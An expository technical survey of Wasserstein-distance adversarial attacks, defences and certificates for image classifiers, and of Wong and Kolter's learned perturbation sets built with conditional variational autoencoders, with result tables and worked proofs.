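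Suppose an image has four white pixels in a row of black ones, two side by side at the left and two more starting 20 places to the right of the first. An attacker moves all the mass of the leftmost pixel onto its neighbour. This moves a quarter of the image's mass by one place, so the distance is 0.25. But the neighbour now has a value of 2, and clipping cuts it to 1. The left-hand group then holds a third of the remaining mass instead of half, as if a sixth of the mass had moved to the right-hand group. The distance from the original is now 3.5, fourteen times what it was before clipping.

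Clipping rarely pushed the 2019 attack's images outside the Wasserstein ball, because the attack often used less than half of its budget. When Hu and colleagues built attacks that reached the edge of the ball, clipping put the images over budget by 50% on average, and by more than 200% in some cases. Strengthening the 2019 attack without fixing the clipping would therefore have counted images outside the ball as successes.

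Their repaired ball adds two conditions to the distance limit:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε, ‖x′‖₁ = ‖x‖₁, and 0 ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1 for every pixel j}.

The equality keeps total brightness fixed, which rules out dimming. The last condition makes the pixel range part of the definition, so the projection must respect it and no clipping is needed afterwards.

For the projection they kept the 2019 algorithm, in which prices on the constraints determine the transport plan, and added one more price per pixel. In normalized units a pixel may hold at most r = 1/‖x‖₁. If w is the image before projection and βⱼ is the existing price on the mass arriving at pixel j, the new price is

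φⱼ = max(0, λ(wⱼ − r) − βⱼ),

and the projected image is z = w − (β + φ)/λ. When φⱼ is positive, the terms cancel and zⱼ equals r exactly, so the pixel stops at full white. When φⱼ is zero, the formula is the old one. The extra mass has to go somewhere else within the budget, and the other prices adjust until it does. For attacks, the algorithm stops only when the plan's cost is within 1% of the budget and the total mass is within 1% of its proper value.

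The extra constraint slowed convergence, so an attack on the whole MNIST test set took 78 minutes instead of 34. Starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous PGD step cut this to 38 minutes.

### Larger steps in a better direction

The repaired projection made the attack slightly weaker. On a standard MNIST network, the average radius needed to cause an error rose from 0.443 to 0.460, as expected with stricter constraints. Two changes to the gradient step then cut the radius to 0.135.

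Hu and colleagues changed both the size and the direction of the attack's step. Before projection, their step can change a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass. In a digit with 100 white pixels, that equals the mass of six white pixels, whereas the 2019 attack changed each pixel by a tenth of the brightness range. The 2019 attack also used only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moved by the same amount regardless of its effect on the classifier. Hu and colleagues moved each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

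They tried the changes one after the other on the networks that had been adversarially trained in 2019. They report each radius multiplied by the number of pixels in the image:

| Accuracy of the 2019 defended network (%) | 20 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2019 attack | 100 | 94 | 91 | 83 |
| MNIST, larger steps | 96 | 88 | 69 | 12 |
| MNIST, larger steps and new direction | 85 | 39 | 8 | 1 |
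| CIFAR-10, 2019 attack | 82 | 82 | 81 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, larger steps | 78 | 55 | 23 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, larger steps and new direction | 58 | 20 | 9 | 1 |

At large radii, nearly all of the effect comes from the step size, while at small radii the direction matters more. The MNIST rows start at 100% even though the network misclassifies about 3% of unchanged digits, so they probably include only digits it classified correctly before the attack.

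A value of 100 on MNIST means a radius of 0.13, since a digit has 784 pixels. The conversion is less certain for CIFAR-10. Dividing 100 by 1,024 pixels gives 0.098, almost exactly the radius at which Wong and colleagues reported an accuracy of 76%, but if the pixel count means a picture's 3,072 colour values, the radius is only 0.033. The 2020 distance also scales each colour channel to a total of 1, while the 2019 distance scales the whole picture, so the same change can be about three times as large under the 2020 definition. Both uncertainties can only make the radius smaller in 2019 units. A value of 100 is therefore at most about 0.1 in those units, so the defended network's accuracy at the 2019 radius is at most about 20%.

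### A sturdier defence, and its limits

Hu and colleagues then trained their own networks against the new attack. At a value of 100, these scored 81% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, compared with 39% and 20% for the 2019 networks. However, the 2019 networks did better against the old attack at large radii. Hu's group suspected that they had overfitted to the weak attack they were trained on.

The new CIFAR-10 figure of 52% is probably also too high, because the attack seems to have got stuck. The network's accuracy fell to 43% at a value of 200 and then stayed at 43% at 400, 800 and 1,600, even though a ball eight times as large contains far more damaging images. The 2019 network's accuracy had fallen to 0% by 1,000. The MNIST results are more plausible, with accuracy falling from 67% at 200 to 14% at 800 and 1% at 1,600.

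Those MNIST figures help to explain why the training gave so little protection against ordinary shifts and rotations. A value of 800 corresponds to a radius of about 1, which is also the average Wasserstein distance between a digit and a copy shifted by 5% of the frame's width. The network had therefore lost most of its robustness by the radius at which the mildest shifts begin. Blurs move an image a smaller distance, but even on the mildest blur the trained MNIST network scored 88.0%, below a standard network's 98.6%. On CIFAR-10, the trained network kept its advantage under stronger blurring, scoring 35.1% against the standard network's 17.8% for a blur 5 pixels wide and 24.7% against 15.4% for 7 pixels.

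The measurements do support one of the original arguments for the Wasserstein distance, that it tracks how far things move. When a digit's shift increases from 5% to 20% of the frame's width, the average Wasserstein distance grows about fourfold, while the ℓ2 distance only doubles, from 5.2 to 10.3.

Hu and colleagues place threat models on a spectrum from narrow sets such as rotations, which a defender can handle by adding rotated pictures to the training data, to expressive sets such as the Wasserstein ball, which are harder to defend against but require no advance knowledge of which changes will turn up. They would have liked something in between, restricted to smooth movements. Besides the limit on variance, they suggested blurring the gradient before each attack step so that neighbouring pixels move together, but they did not test this.

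### Where the budget went

At ICML in July 2020, Wu and colleagues at the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute reached the same conclusion about the 2019 attack by a different route. They attributed the problem to the projection step, which they tested on two random 400-pixel images separated by a Wasserstein distance of 0.797, projecting one onto balls centred on the other. An exact projection onto a ball of radius 0.5 should end on the boundary, at a distance of 0.5 from the centre, but the 2019 algorithm ended at 0.267. Weakening the entropy term raised this distance to as much as 0.437, but weakening it further made the algorithm fail numerically. A ball of radius 1 already contained the image, so the projection should have left it unchanged, but the algorithm moved it to between 0.356 and 0.555 from the centre.

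The cause is a mismatch of scale between the two parts of the 2019 objective. When w is close to the original image, the squared difference between w and z can be almost zero, while the entropy term is still far from zero. For a uniform image of n pixels, the plan that leaves every pixel alone gives the entropy term its worst possible value, −log n, so the algorithm spreads the mass around even though this makes the fit worse. Moves that cancel out then use up much of the budget. The entropy term also grows with the number of pixels, so larger images need a weaker entropy setting.

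This is especially harmful in PGD, which projects repeatedly. With small steps, each projection moves the image back toward the centre of the ball by about as much as the gradient step moved it outward, so the attack makes no progress. Large steps overcome this, which is probably why they helped Hu and colleagues so much, but they also make the search erratic. On 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5, the 2019 attack ended at an average distance of 0.110, about a fifth of the budget.

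### Searching over plans

Wu and colleagues got rid of the problem by searching over transport plans instead of images. A plan Π determines the attacked image, whose pixels are the column sums Πᵀ1, so the attacker can solve

maximize loss(Πᵀ1, y) over Π ≥ 0, subject to Π1 = x and Σ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ ≤ δ,

where δ is ε times the image's total mass. The destination image no longer appears as a separate unknown with a constraint of its own. What remains is one condition per row, that pixel i sends out exactly xᵢ, and a single budget that ties the rows together.

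Projecting a table G onto this set needs only one price, λ, on transport cost:

1. Subtract λCᵢⱼ from every entry of G, which penalizes long moves.
2. Replace each row by the nearest row of non-negative numbers that adds up to xᵢ. This takes a sort and a threshold.
3. Compute the cost of the resulting plan. If it is over budget, raise λ, and if it is under, lower λ.
4. Repeat, halving the range of possible λ each time.

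In a small example, a pixel has mass 1, which can stay put at a transport cost of 0 or move to a neighbour at a cost of 1 per unit. The gradient step has produced the row (0.9, 0.7), and the budget is 0.1. With λ = 0, the nearest valid row is (0.6, 0.4), whose cost of 0.4 exceeds the budget. With λ = 0.6, the row becomes (0.9, 0.1), which is already valid and has a cost of exactly 0.1. Each trial halves the range that could contain λ, so 15 rounds are normally enough to find it to about four decimal places. The 2019 algorithm needed between 80 and 92 rounds per projection on MNIST at its original settings.

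Their other attack avoids projection by using the Frank-Wolfe method (1956). At each step t, it approximates the loss as a linear function of the plan and finds the permitted plan Π̂ that maximizes this approximation. It then moves part of the way from the current plan Π to Π̂, giving (1 − η)Π + ηΠ̂, with η = 2/(t + 1). This mixture is also permitted because the permitted set is convex.

Finding Π̂ also reduces to finding a single multiplier, λ. Let Hᵢⱼ be low where moving mass from i to j would raise the loss. For a given λ, pixel i should send all its mass to whichever j has the lowest Hᵢⱼ + λCᵢⱼ. At the right λ, however, there are usually ties. If a pixel should send half its mass to a neighbour and keep the other half, λ makes the two options equally good but doesn't determine the split, so a rounding error can send all the mass to the neighbour and exceed the budget. Wu and colleagues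 therefore put back a small entropy term, which divides the mass among near-ties in proportion to exp(−(Hᵢⱼ + λCᵢⱼ)/γ). This term does less harm here than in the 2019 projection, because there is no vanishing squared difference for it to outweigh and γ can be small without slowing the method.

Neither attack keeps pixel values within the valid range while it runs. On MNIST, where many pixels are already white, the attacked images had values of up to 4.1. Wu's group corrected the images afterwards with a slower projection that also limits how much each pixel can receive. On a standard MNIST network at radius 0.1, this correction raised accuracy under the projection-based attack from 42.6% to 63.4%, so much of the attack's apparent strength had come from out-of-range pixel values.

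### How far the accuracies fell

The accuracies below are measured with that repair applied to the two new attacks. The 2019 attack kept its pixel-range violations, which, if anything, made it look stronger. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it used its original entropy settings.

| Network | Radius | 2019 attack (%) | PGD, exact projection (%) | Frank-Wolfe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.1 | 96.5 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
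| MNIST, standard | 0.3 | 78.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, defended in 2019 | 0.1 | 95.0 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.001 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.005 | 85.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, defended in 2019 | 0.005 | 81.5 | 42.2 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.005 | 52.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A radius of 0.005 is a twentieth of the radius used for the main CIFAR-10 result of 2019. In an evenly lit 32 × 32 image, it lets the attacker move the light of about five pixels by one position, which was enough to make an undefended network misclassify almost every image. Tuning the old attack's entropy term lowered the network's accuracy under that attack from 85.7% to 65.6%, still far above the 3.4% under the newer attack. The ImageNet row is based on only 100 photographs, 72 of which the network classified correctly when they were unchanged.

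The 2019 defence did worst on MNIST. Under the exact attack at radius 0.1, the defended network's accuracy was 1.1%, compared with 63.4% for an undefended one. Training against the weak attack had made the network much easier to break. On CIFAR-10, the training raised accuracy under attack from 3% to 42%, but only at a tiny radius.

The two 2020 attacks also gave different results. Hu and colleagues' attack left the defended MNIST network with 39% accuracy at a radius of 0.13, whereas Wu and colleagues' attack reduced it to 1.1% at 0.1. Measured accuracy can even rise with the radius, although true worst-case accuracy cannot, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. On the same network, accuracy under the Frank-Wolfe attack was 4.8% at radius 0.1 and 39.6% at 0.5, because the final step, which returns pixels to their valid range, undid much of the attack's effect.

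Both groups focused on standard networks and networks trained against Wasserstein attacks. The remaining 2019 figure, 61% on CIFAR-10 for a network certified against ℓ∞ changes, therefore comes only from the weak attack and may be as inflated as the 76% was.

The new methods were also faster per round. The exact projection was five to seven times as fast as the 2019 projection on the small datasets and about twice as fast on ImageNet, and Frank-Wolfe was two to three times faster again. The old method spent much of its time evaluating the Lambert function, which requires solving a separate equation for every pixel. On a different graphics card, however, the old projection was slightly faster per round than the exact one on ImageNet.

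Wu and colleagues used Frank-Wolfe for adversarial training. Their MNIST network kept 59.7% accuracy at radius 0.5 under the strongest of the three attacks, compared with 0.6% for the 2019 network. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 56.8% at radius 0.005, compared with 41.2% for its 2019 counterpart. Training on MNIST with radii of 0.4 and 0.5 collapsed.

### Noise on the flows between pixels

By then a certificate already existed for the Wasserstein ball, and stronger attacks could not overturn it. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) adapted randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it. Adding noise to the pixels gives a guarantee in terms of pixel differences. To get a guarantee in terms of transport, Levine and Feizi described images through flows and added noise to the flows.

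Mass can move between any two pixels in single steps between adjacent pixels. A transport plan can therefore be described by the net flow across each border between neighbours, with flows to the left or upward counted as negative. An MNIST digit has only 1,512 such borders, far fewer than the entries in a full transport plan, which has one for every pair of pixels. For a set of flows δ, the total distance moved is ‖δ‖₁, the sum of their absolute values, because each unit that crosses a border moves one step. Levine and Feizi proved that the smallest ‖δ‖₁ among flows that turn one image into another equals the Wasserstein distance between them, provided that distance between pixels is counted in horizontal and vertical steps.

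In one dimension the flows are easy to find. To shift the strip (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) one place to the right, a third of the mass must cross each of the first three borders and none crosses the other two, so the total flow is 1. No other flows produce this shift. In two dimensions, many different flows can produce the same result, because mass can also move in a loop without changing the image. The theorem uses the flows with the smallest total.

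This turns an awkward set into a familiar one. Seen as a list of flows, an attack of Wasserstein size ρ is a shift of ℓ1 length ρ, and researchers already knew how to certify against ℓ1 shifts by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. The smoothed classifier works as follows:

1. Draw an independent Laplace number, with standard deviation σ, for every border between adjacent pixels.
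2. Move that much mass across each border. Some pixels may go negative, but the total stays the same.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network that has trained on images with this kind of noise.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the most frequent label.

Shifting a Laplace distribution by a distance ρ changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(√2ρ/σ). An attack can therefore shrink the winning label's share of the votes and raise a rival's share by at most that factor each. If the winner starts out ahead by a factor of exp(2√2ρ/σ), it stays ahead.

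The attacks of 2019 and 2020 measured distance in a straight line, under which a diagonal move costs 1.41 and not 2, so the certified radius has to shrink by a factor of √2. If the winning label has at least a share p of the votes and the rest all go to one rival, the certified radius in straight-line terms is

R = (σ/4) · log(p/(1 − p)).

A share of 99% certifies about 1.15σ. The theorem compares images with the same total brightness, so the dimming trick falls outside it.

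Ordinary Laplace noise on the pixels also certifies a small Wasserstein ball, because moving a unit of mass changes the pixels by at most two units in total, one lost and one gained. In theory, adding the noise to the flows improves on this simpler method by a factor of only √2. In the experiments, the flow method's best median radius on MNIST was 0.0132, about twice the simpler method's 0.0062, because the base network is more accurate with noisy flows. At σ = 0.02, the network classified 79.7% of single noisy digits correctly with noise on the flows and 67.1% with noise on the pixels. Flow noise changes a patch's total brightness only where it crosses the patch's outer edge, since flows between pixels inside the patch leave the total unchanged. In a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, the variance of that total is 40σ² with noisy flows and 100σ² with noisy pixels.

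### The size of the certificate

Levine and Feizi report the median certified radius. At least half of the test images are classified correctly and have a certified radius at least this large. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Accuracy on unchanged images (%) | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7 | 0.0101 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.0 | 0.0132 |
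| MNIST | 0.02 | 94.0 | 0.0095 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 74.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.0 | 0.000101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.6 | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 61.7 | 0.000127 |

More noise gives a larger certified radius for the same vote but makes the vote less decisive, so the radius peaks at a moderate σ. The number of samples also limits the radius, since even a unanimous vote of 10,000 samples certifies only about 2σ. The median image already reaches that limit at the lowest noise levels. More samples would help there, but less so at the best settings, where the main limit is how decisive the votes are.

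These sets are very small. On MNIST, the best median radius lets an attacker move slightly more than one white pixel by one place in a digit made of 100 white pixels. On CIFAR-10, it lets an attacker move less than a quarter of the light in a single pixel by one place in an evenly lit picture. The CIFAR-10 radius is about 1/450 of the one used in 2019.

The smoothed networks appeared much more robust to attack than their certificates guaranteed. Levine and Feizi ran the 2019 attack against them, using 128 noisy copies to estimate each gradient and counting every abstention as an error. The median radius that the MNIST network withstood was about a hundred times its median certified radius. Smoothed networks outperformed undefended ones on both datasets. Adversarial training did better than smoothing on CIFAR-10 and at large radii on MNIST, but smoothing did better at small radii on MNIST.

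They called for better certificates and better attacks, since weakness in either could explain the gap. The 2020 results suggest that weak attacks explained much of it. The exact attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 30% at a radius of 0.001, only about four times the best median certificate. The two figures come from different networks, so they only roughly indicate the remaining gap. The comparison with adversarial training also needs redoing, because the adversarially trained MNIST network had 1.1% accuracy under a stronger attack.

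### After 2020

Later work on single inputs builds on the flow idea. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) extends it so that existing certification methods for ℓ1 balls, or for any convex shape with flat faces, can be applied to the Wasserstein ball. Certification with the ℓ1 methods is incomplete, meaning that it can fail to certify a robust network, while certification with the methods for flat-faced shapes can be complete, meaning that it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. The paper also proposes a PGD attack that needs much less computation than earlier ones.

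*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied both the attack and the smoothing defence to sequences of single measurements. Such data should be well suited to a certificate, because in one dimension each change corresponds to exactly one set of flows. Smoothing recovered some accuracy against small attacks but gave no reasonable defence at a distance of around 0.06, and the paper describes its success as limited.

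More recent research has tended to apply Wasserstein distance to whole datasets, as Le's group did in 2025 and Abdollahpoorrostam's did in 2026. For single colour images, the best median radius that Levine and Feizi certified is less than a thousandth of the Wasserstein distance between a CIFAR-10 photograph and the same photograph rotated by 5°.

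## 2020: defining a perturbation set from examples

The Wasserstein ball replaced one distance formula with another, and both formulas allow unwanted changes. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) instead learn the perturbation set from examples. They start with pairs of images (x, x̃) in which x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same photograph with fog added. A neural network learns from these pairs to make similar changes, and the perturbation set is everything the network can produce within a certain limit. Wong and Kolter presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021.

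The network is a generator, g(z, x). It takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, and returns a changed image. If the changes were rotations, one of the numbers might come to control the angle. The learned perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

This constraint is again a norm ball, but on latent vectors instead of pixels. An attacker can run PGD on z instead of on the image, and projecting back onto the ball again takes one line of arithmetic. The resulting set of images can still have a very complicated shape because the generator maps latent vectors to images nonlinearly.

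Checking whether an image lies in S(x) is harder than checking whether it lies in an ℓ∞ ball, because it requires searching for a latent vector that produces the image instead of just comparing pixels. The radius is also harder to interpret. A latent radius of 28 is meaningful only for one trained generator, whereas an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 means eight brightness levels for every image and classifier.

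The method also needs pairs of original and changed images. Wong and Kolter assume that someone can collect ordinary, non-adversarial changes, and they make no other assumption about what the changes are. This suits weather, lighting or camera faults, but it suits a deliberate attacker less well, because the pairs show changes that have already happened and an attacker may choose a different one.

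### Two properties of a useful set

A learned set has no official definition to check it against. Locus Lab concedes in its account of the work that readers should be suspicious of a set defined by a deep network, because it might miss real changes or include unrealistic ones. Wong and Kolter therefore propose two properties to measure on pairs not used to train the generator.

The necessary subset property requires the set to contain a close match for each real changed image. For a pair (x, x̃), S(x) has the property with approximation error δ if it contains some x′ with d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ, where d is a distance such as the mean squared difference between pixels. The error is the minimum of d(g(z, x), x̃) over all z in the ball, and PGD can search for it by stepping downhill instead of up. The search may miss the best match, so the measured error may be too high but never too low.

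A set containing every possible image would pass this test perfectly but be useless. The sufficient likelihood property is meant to rule out such a set. It uses a random process that draws z from a distribution confined to the ball, computes g(z, x), and centres a probability distribution over images on the result. The set has the property at level δ if the density of that distribution at the real x̃, averaged over the draws of z, is at least δ. In practice, random members of the set should then resemble real changed images, which also makes them useful as extra training data.

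Locus Lab argues that the necessary subset property justifies using the set as a threat model, because the worst loss within the set is then an upper bound on the worst loss over the real changed images. This bound is guaranteed only when the approximation error is zero, since otherwise a classifier can classify x′ correctly but misclassify x̃.

The gap between x′ and x̃ was not small in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, the average squared error was 0.005 per colour value. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 1 if they were rescaled to unit variance. By comparison, the largest change in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.7. The mismatch will usually do no harm because nobody chose it to fool a classifier, but robustness on the learned set is still only evidence of robustness to real corrupted images, not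 proof of it.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

Many kinds of generator could fill the role of g, and other groups were trying some that need no pairs. Wong and Kolter chose a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which Sohn and colleagues introduced in 2015, because they could prove something about it. A CVAE has three networks:

- The encoder takes both x and x̃ and returns a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors, with a mean μ(x, x̃) and a standard deviation σ(x, x̃) for each latent dimension. This distribution describes the particular change that turned x into x̃.
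- The prior network takes only x and returns another Gaussian, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). It describes which latent vectors are plausible for x when the change is unknown.
- The decoder takes a latent vector and x and returns an image. It becomes the generator.

In each training step, the encoder processes a pair, the program draws a latent vector z from the encoder's Gaussian, and the decoder tries to rebuild x̃ from z and x. Training minimizes, up to a constant,

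average of ½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² + KL(encoder's Gaussian ‖ prior's Gaussian).

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. For these Gaussians it is a sum over latent dimensions of

½(ρ − 1 − log ρ + d²),

where ρ is the encoder's variance divided by the prior's, and d is the distance between their means in units of the prior's standard deviation. The reconstruction term rewards latent vectors that describe the change in detail. The KL term keeps those vectors close to what the prior network predicts from x alone.

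Wong and Kolter report little blur in their autoencoder's images, since the decoder receives the original image as an input and only has to change it. Other autoencoders of this family have a reputation for blurry images.

After training, the encoder is not needed to produce new changes. For a new image x, the prior network computes μ(x) and σ(x), and any u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε gives a latent vector z = μ(x) + σ(x) · u. The generator includes this shift and rescaling, so the ball of vectors u is the same for every image. From here on, latent distances are measured in u, with the prior's centre at zero.

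The decoder is trained on latent vectors from the encoder, but the perturbation set uses only latent vectors from a ball around the prior's centre. A decoder that reconstructs x̃ very well might do so only from vectors outside that ball.

### Theorem 1: a close match exists

Theorem 1 closes this gap. For one pair, let e be the average squared error ‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² when z comes from the encoder. Suppose the KL divergence in latent dimension i is at most Kᵢ/2. Choose a share of probability, 1 − α, and let r be the radius of the ball that holds this share of a standard Gaussian with as many dimensions as the latent space. Then some latent vector within a distance

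ε = Br + √(ΣKᵢ)

of the prior's centre produces an image whose squared error is at most e/(1 − α). The constant B depends on the Kᵢ and is at least 1.

The proof has three steps:

1. Within distance r of the encoder's mean, in units of the encoder's own standard deviations, some vector has an error of at most e/(1 − α). If every vector in that ball did worse, the ball alone would contribute more than (1 − α) × e/(1 − α) = e to the average, which is impossible.
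2. The KL term limits how differently the encoder and prior can be placed. Since ρ − 1 − log ρ and d² are never negative, each is at most Kᵢ. The means are therefore at most √Kᵢ apart in dimension i, and ρ must lie in a range around 1. B is the square root of the largest ρ allowed in any dimension.
3. To reach the good vector from the prior's centre, go first to the encoder's mean, which is at most √(ΣKᵢ) away, and then to the vector, which is at most Br further. The triangle inequality gives the sum.

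In an example with two latent dimensions, a share of 95%, and K = 0.1 in each dimension, the starting radius is 2.45, which holds 95% of a two-dimensional Gaussian. Solving ρ − 1 − log ρ = 0.1 gives a range for ρ of 0.62 to 1.52, so B = √1.52 ≈ 1.23. The encoder's ball reaches 1.23 × 2.45 ≈ 3.01 in the prior's units, and the gap between the means adds √0.2 ≈ 0.45, which brings the radius to about 3.46. This larger ball contains an image whose squared error is at most 1/0.95 times the average, or about 5% above it.

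As e and the Kᵢ approach zero, the error bound falls to zero and the radius shrinks to r. Wong and Kolter note that real autoencoders may never reach these limits. No CVAE can bring both e and every Kᵢ to zero if an image has more than one changed version. When every Kᵢ is zero, the encoder returns the same Gaussian for the foggy frog and the blurred one. The latent vector z then carries no information about which one the decoder should rebuild, so a useful perturbation set always needs some KL divergence.

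At realistic sizes, the theorem requires a radius well above the one in use. The generator for rotated and shifted digits has 128 latent dimensions, an average KL divergence of 22.2 and a chosen radius of 14. For a pair with that divergence, the Kᵢ add up to 44.4 and B is at least 1.44. A ball holding 95% of a 128-dimensional Gaussian has radius 12.5, so the theorem requires a radius of at least 1.44 × 12.5 + 6.7, or about 24.6. Even a 1% share, which multiplies the error bound by a hundred, requires a radius of more than 20.

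*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), which uses learned sets as specifications for verifying neural networks, describes this line of work as showing that generative models can "provably" capture such shifts. The proof explains why training a CVAE should improve the set. But the evidence that any particular set captures the shifts at its chosen radius comes from measured errors, which Wong and Kolter compute on held-out data.

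### Theorem 2: the average member

Theorem 2 concerns random members of the set instead of the best one. Draw u from a standard Gaussian cut off at radius r, and the average squared error of the resulting images is at most

H · e/(1 − α),

where H grows exponentially with the Kᵢ and with r. Because the decoder's probability distribution is a Gaussian centred on its output, a low average error implies a high likelihood for x̃, which is the sufficient likelihood property.

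H appears because the proof converts an average over the encoder's Gaussian into an average over the prior's. The encoder's average constrains the error less wherever the prior puts more weight than the encoder, so H has to account for the largest ratio of the prior's density to the encoder's. The ratio between two Gaussians with different means grows exponentially far from the centre, so there would be no bound without the cut-off.

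In the two-dimensional example, the constants in the proof give H ≈ 540,000. The proof drops a factor of ½ from an exponent, and restoring it reduces H to about 900. H is also a product of one factor per latent dimension, so with 128 dimensions the bound's numerical value has no practical use. In their experiments, Wong and Kolter estimate the average error directly from five random samples per pair.

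Wong and Kolter regard part of the difference between the theorems as desirable. A set that covers fog, snow and blur should contain many images that look nothing like a given foggy picture x̃, so a random member will usually be far from it. If the average error were as small as the smallest error, every member would be nearly the same image.

This makes the sufficient likelihood property less useful for ruling out sets that contain too much. A high average error may come from legitimate variety or from invalid examples, and the average alone is not enough to tell which.

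### The radius comes from the farthest example

The radius ε decides how much the set contains, and training does not determine it. Wong and Kolter run the encoder on validation pairs, measure how far each encoding lies from the prior's centre, and take the largest distance:

ε = max over validation pairs of ‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x))/σ(x)‖₂.

Every validation pair then has its encoding inside the ball, so the set contains a version of each changed image about as accurate as the decoder can produce. Locus Lab demonstrates this with a CVAE trained on one CIFAR-10 picture of a frog and 12 corrupted copies. The farthest encoding is at a distance of 10.58, which Locus Lab rounds up to a radius of 11. Within that radius, a search finds matches for the corrupted frogs with a mean squared error below 0.002, compared with 0.017 for random samples. The example tests on its training images, so it illustrates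 the calculation but doesn't measure how well the set covers new pictures.

Because the radius is a maximum, one image can determine it for all of them. On the full CIFAR-10 task, half of the encodings lie within 3.9 of the centre and three-quarters within 10.2, but the chosen radius is 28. Adding validation data can raise the maximum but not lower it. A single mismatched pair, such as a foggy image of a frog with a photograph of a ship, could enlarge the set around every image.

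Wong and Kolter accept a large perturbation set because they consider it worse to leave out real changes. They acknowledge that a large set also includes changes nobody observed, which may be useful or unwanted. An attacker will look for these unobserved changes. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so most of the room the attacker gains is where real encodings are rarest.

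A smaller radius can exclude whole types of corruption, whereas a smaller ε in a pixel ball makes every change fainter. In the CIFAR-10 set, each type of corruption occupies its own range of distances from the centre. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. A user can't tell from the set's definition which types are missing.

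### What else the set may contain

The overapproximation error is the largest distance from a real changed image to any member of the learned set. Neither theorem bounds it, because a function can be tiny on average and enormous at one point. Wong and Kolter give an example with a single latent number z. Let the error be

δₐ(z) = a − a³|z| when |z| < 1/a², and 0 everywhere else.

This is a triangular spike of height a on a base of width 2/a². Its area is 1/a, so its average under a standard Gaussian is less than 1/a. The average is about 0.04 when a = 10 and about 0.004 when a = 100. As a grows, the average goes to zero while the maximum goes to infinity. Similarly, a CVAE could have a very low training loss and still produce an absurd image from some small region of its latent ball, where PGD might find it.

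Wong and Kolter report the overapproximation error to show how far the generator can stray, but they do not try to minimize it. A good set may have a large error. For example, a set of rotations should contain digits turned 45° to the left and to the right, which are far apart in pixel distance. Their figures come from a PGD search, so the true errors could be larger.

The method also doesn't ensure that every member of the set keeps its label. The class label does not appear in either property, in the training objective or in the rule for choosing ε. The collected pairs keep their labels because someone chose them that way, but the set also contains blends and extensions of the collected changes. For example, a generator trained on digits rotated by up to 45° might produce much larger rotations at the edge of its ball, possibly large enough to turn a 6 into a 9.

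Wong and Kolter's lighting experiments come close to this problem. They trained a generator on photographs of scenes under different lighting, and at the full radius of 17, dark shadows began to obscure objects in the worst-case images. A classifier that fails on an object hidden in darkness hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Large pixel balls have the same weakness, but a simple calculation can expose it there, while someone has to look at the images to find it in a learned set.

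### Digits, where the true set is known

On MNIST, Wong and Kolter tested the method on changes that a formula can already describe. An exact formula is always better than a learned copy, so the purpose was to see how good the copy would be. They tried ℓ∞ noise with a radius of 0.3 and spatial changes that they call rotation, translation and skew. The spatial changes rotate a digit by up to 45° in either direction, scale it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and place it at random in a 42 × 42 frame.

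| Learned set | Latent radius | Error of closest image found | Average error of random samples | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise, fully connected network | 28 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| ℓ∞ noise, convolutional network | 29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Spatial, fresh changes throughout training | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Spatial, one changed copy per digit | 14 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.34 |
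| Spatial, five changed copies per digit | 14 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

For spatial changes, the closest image in the set has about a fifth of the error of a random sample, so the set contains many different transformations, including one close to the correct one. For ℓ∞ noise, the closest image has only about 20% less error than a random sample, so searching the set hardly helps.

The noise result may be even weaker than it looks. Wong and Kolter do not state the brightness scale, but on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of at most 0.3 has a mean square of at most 0.09, so the errors probably refer to rescaled pixels. The usual rescaling for MNIST divides by a standard deviation of about 0.31. Uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 then has a mean square of about 0.32, which equals the average error of the random samples. If this reading is right, a generator that returned the clean digit unchanged would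 have done as well on average as the learned one.

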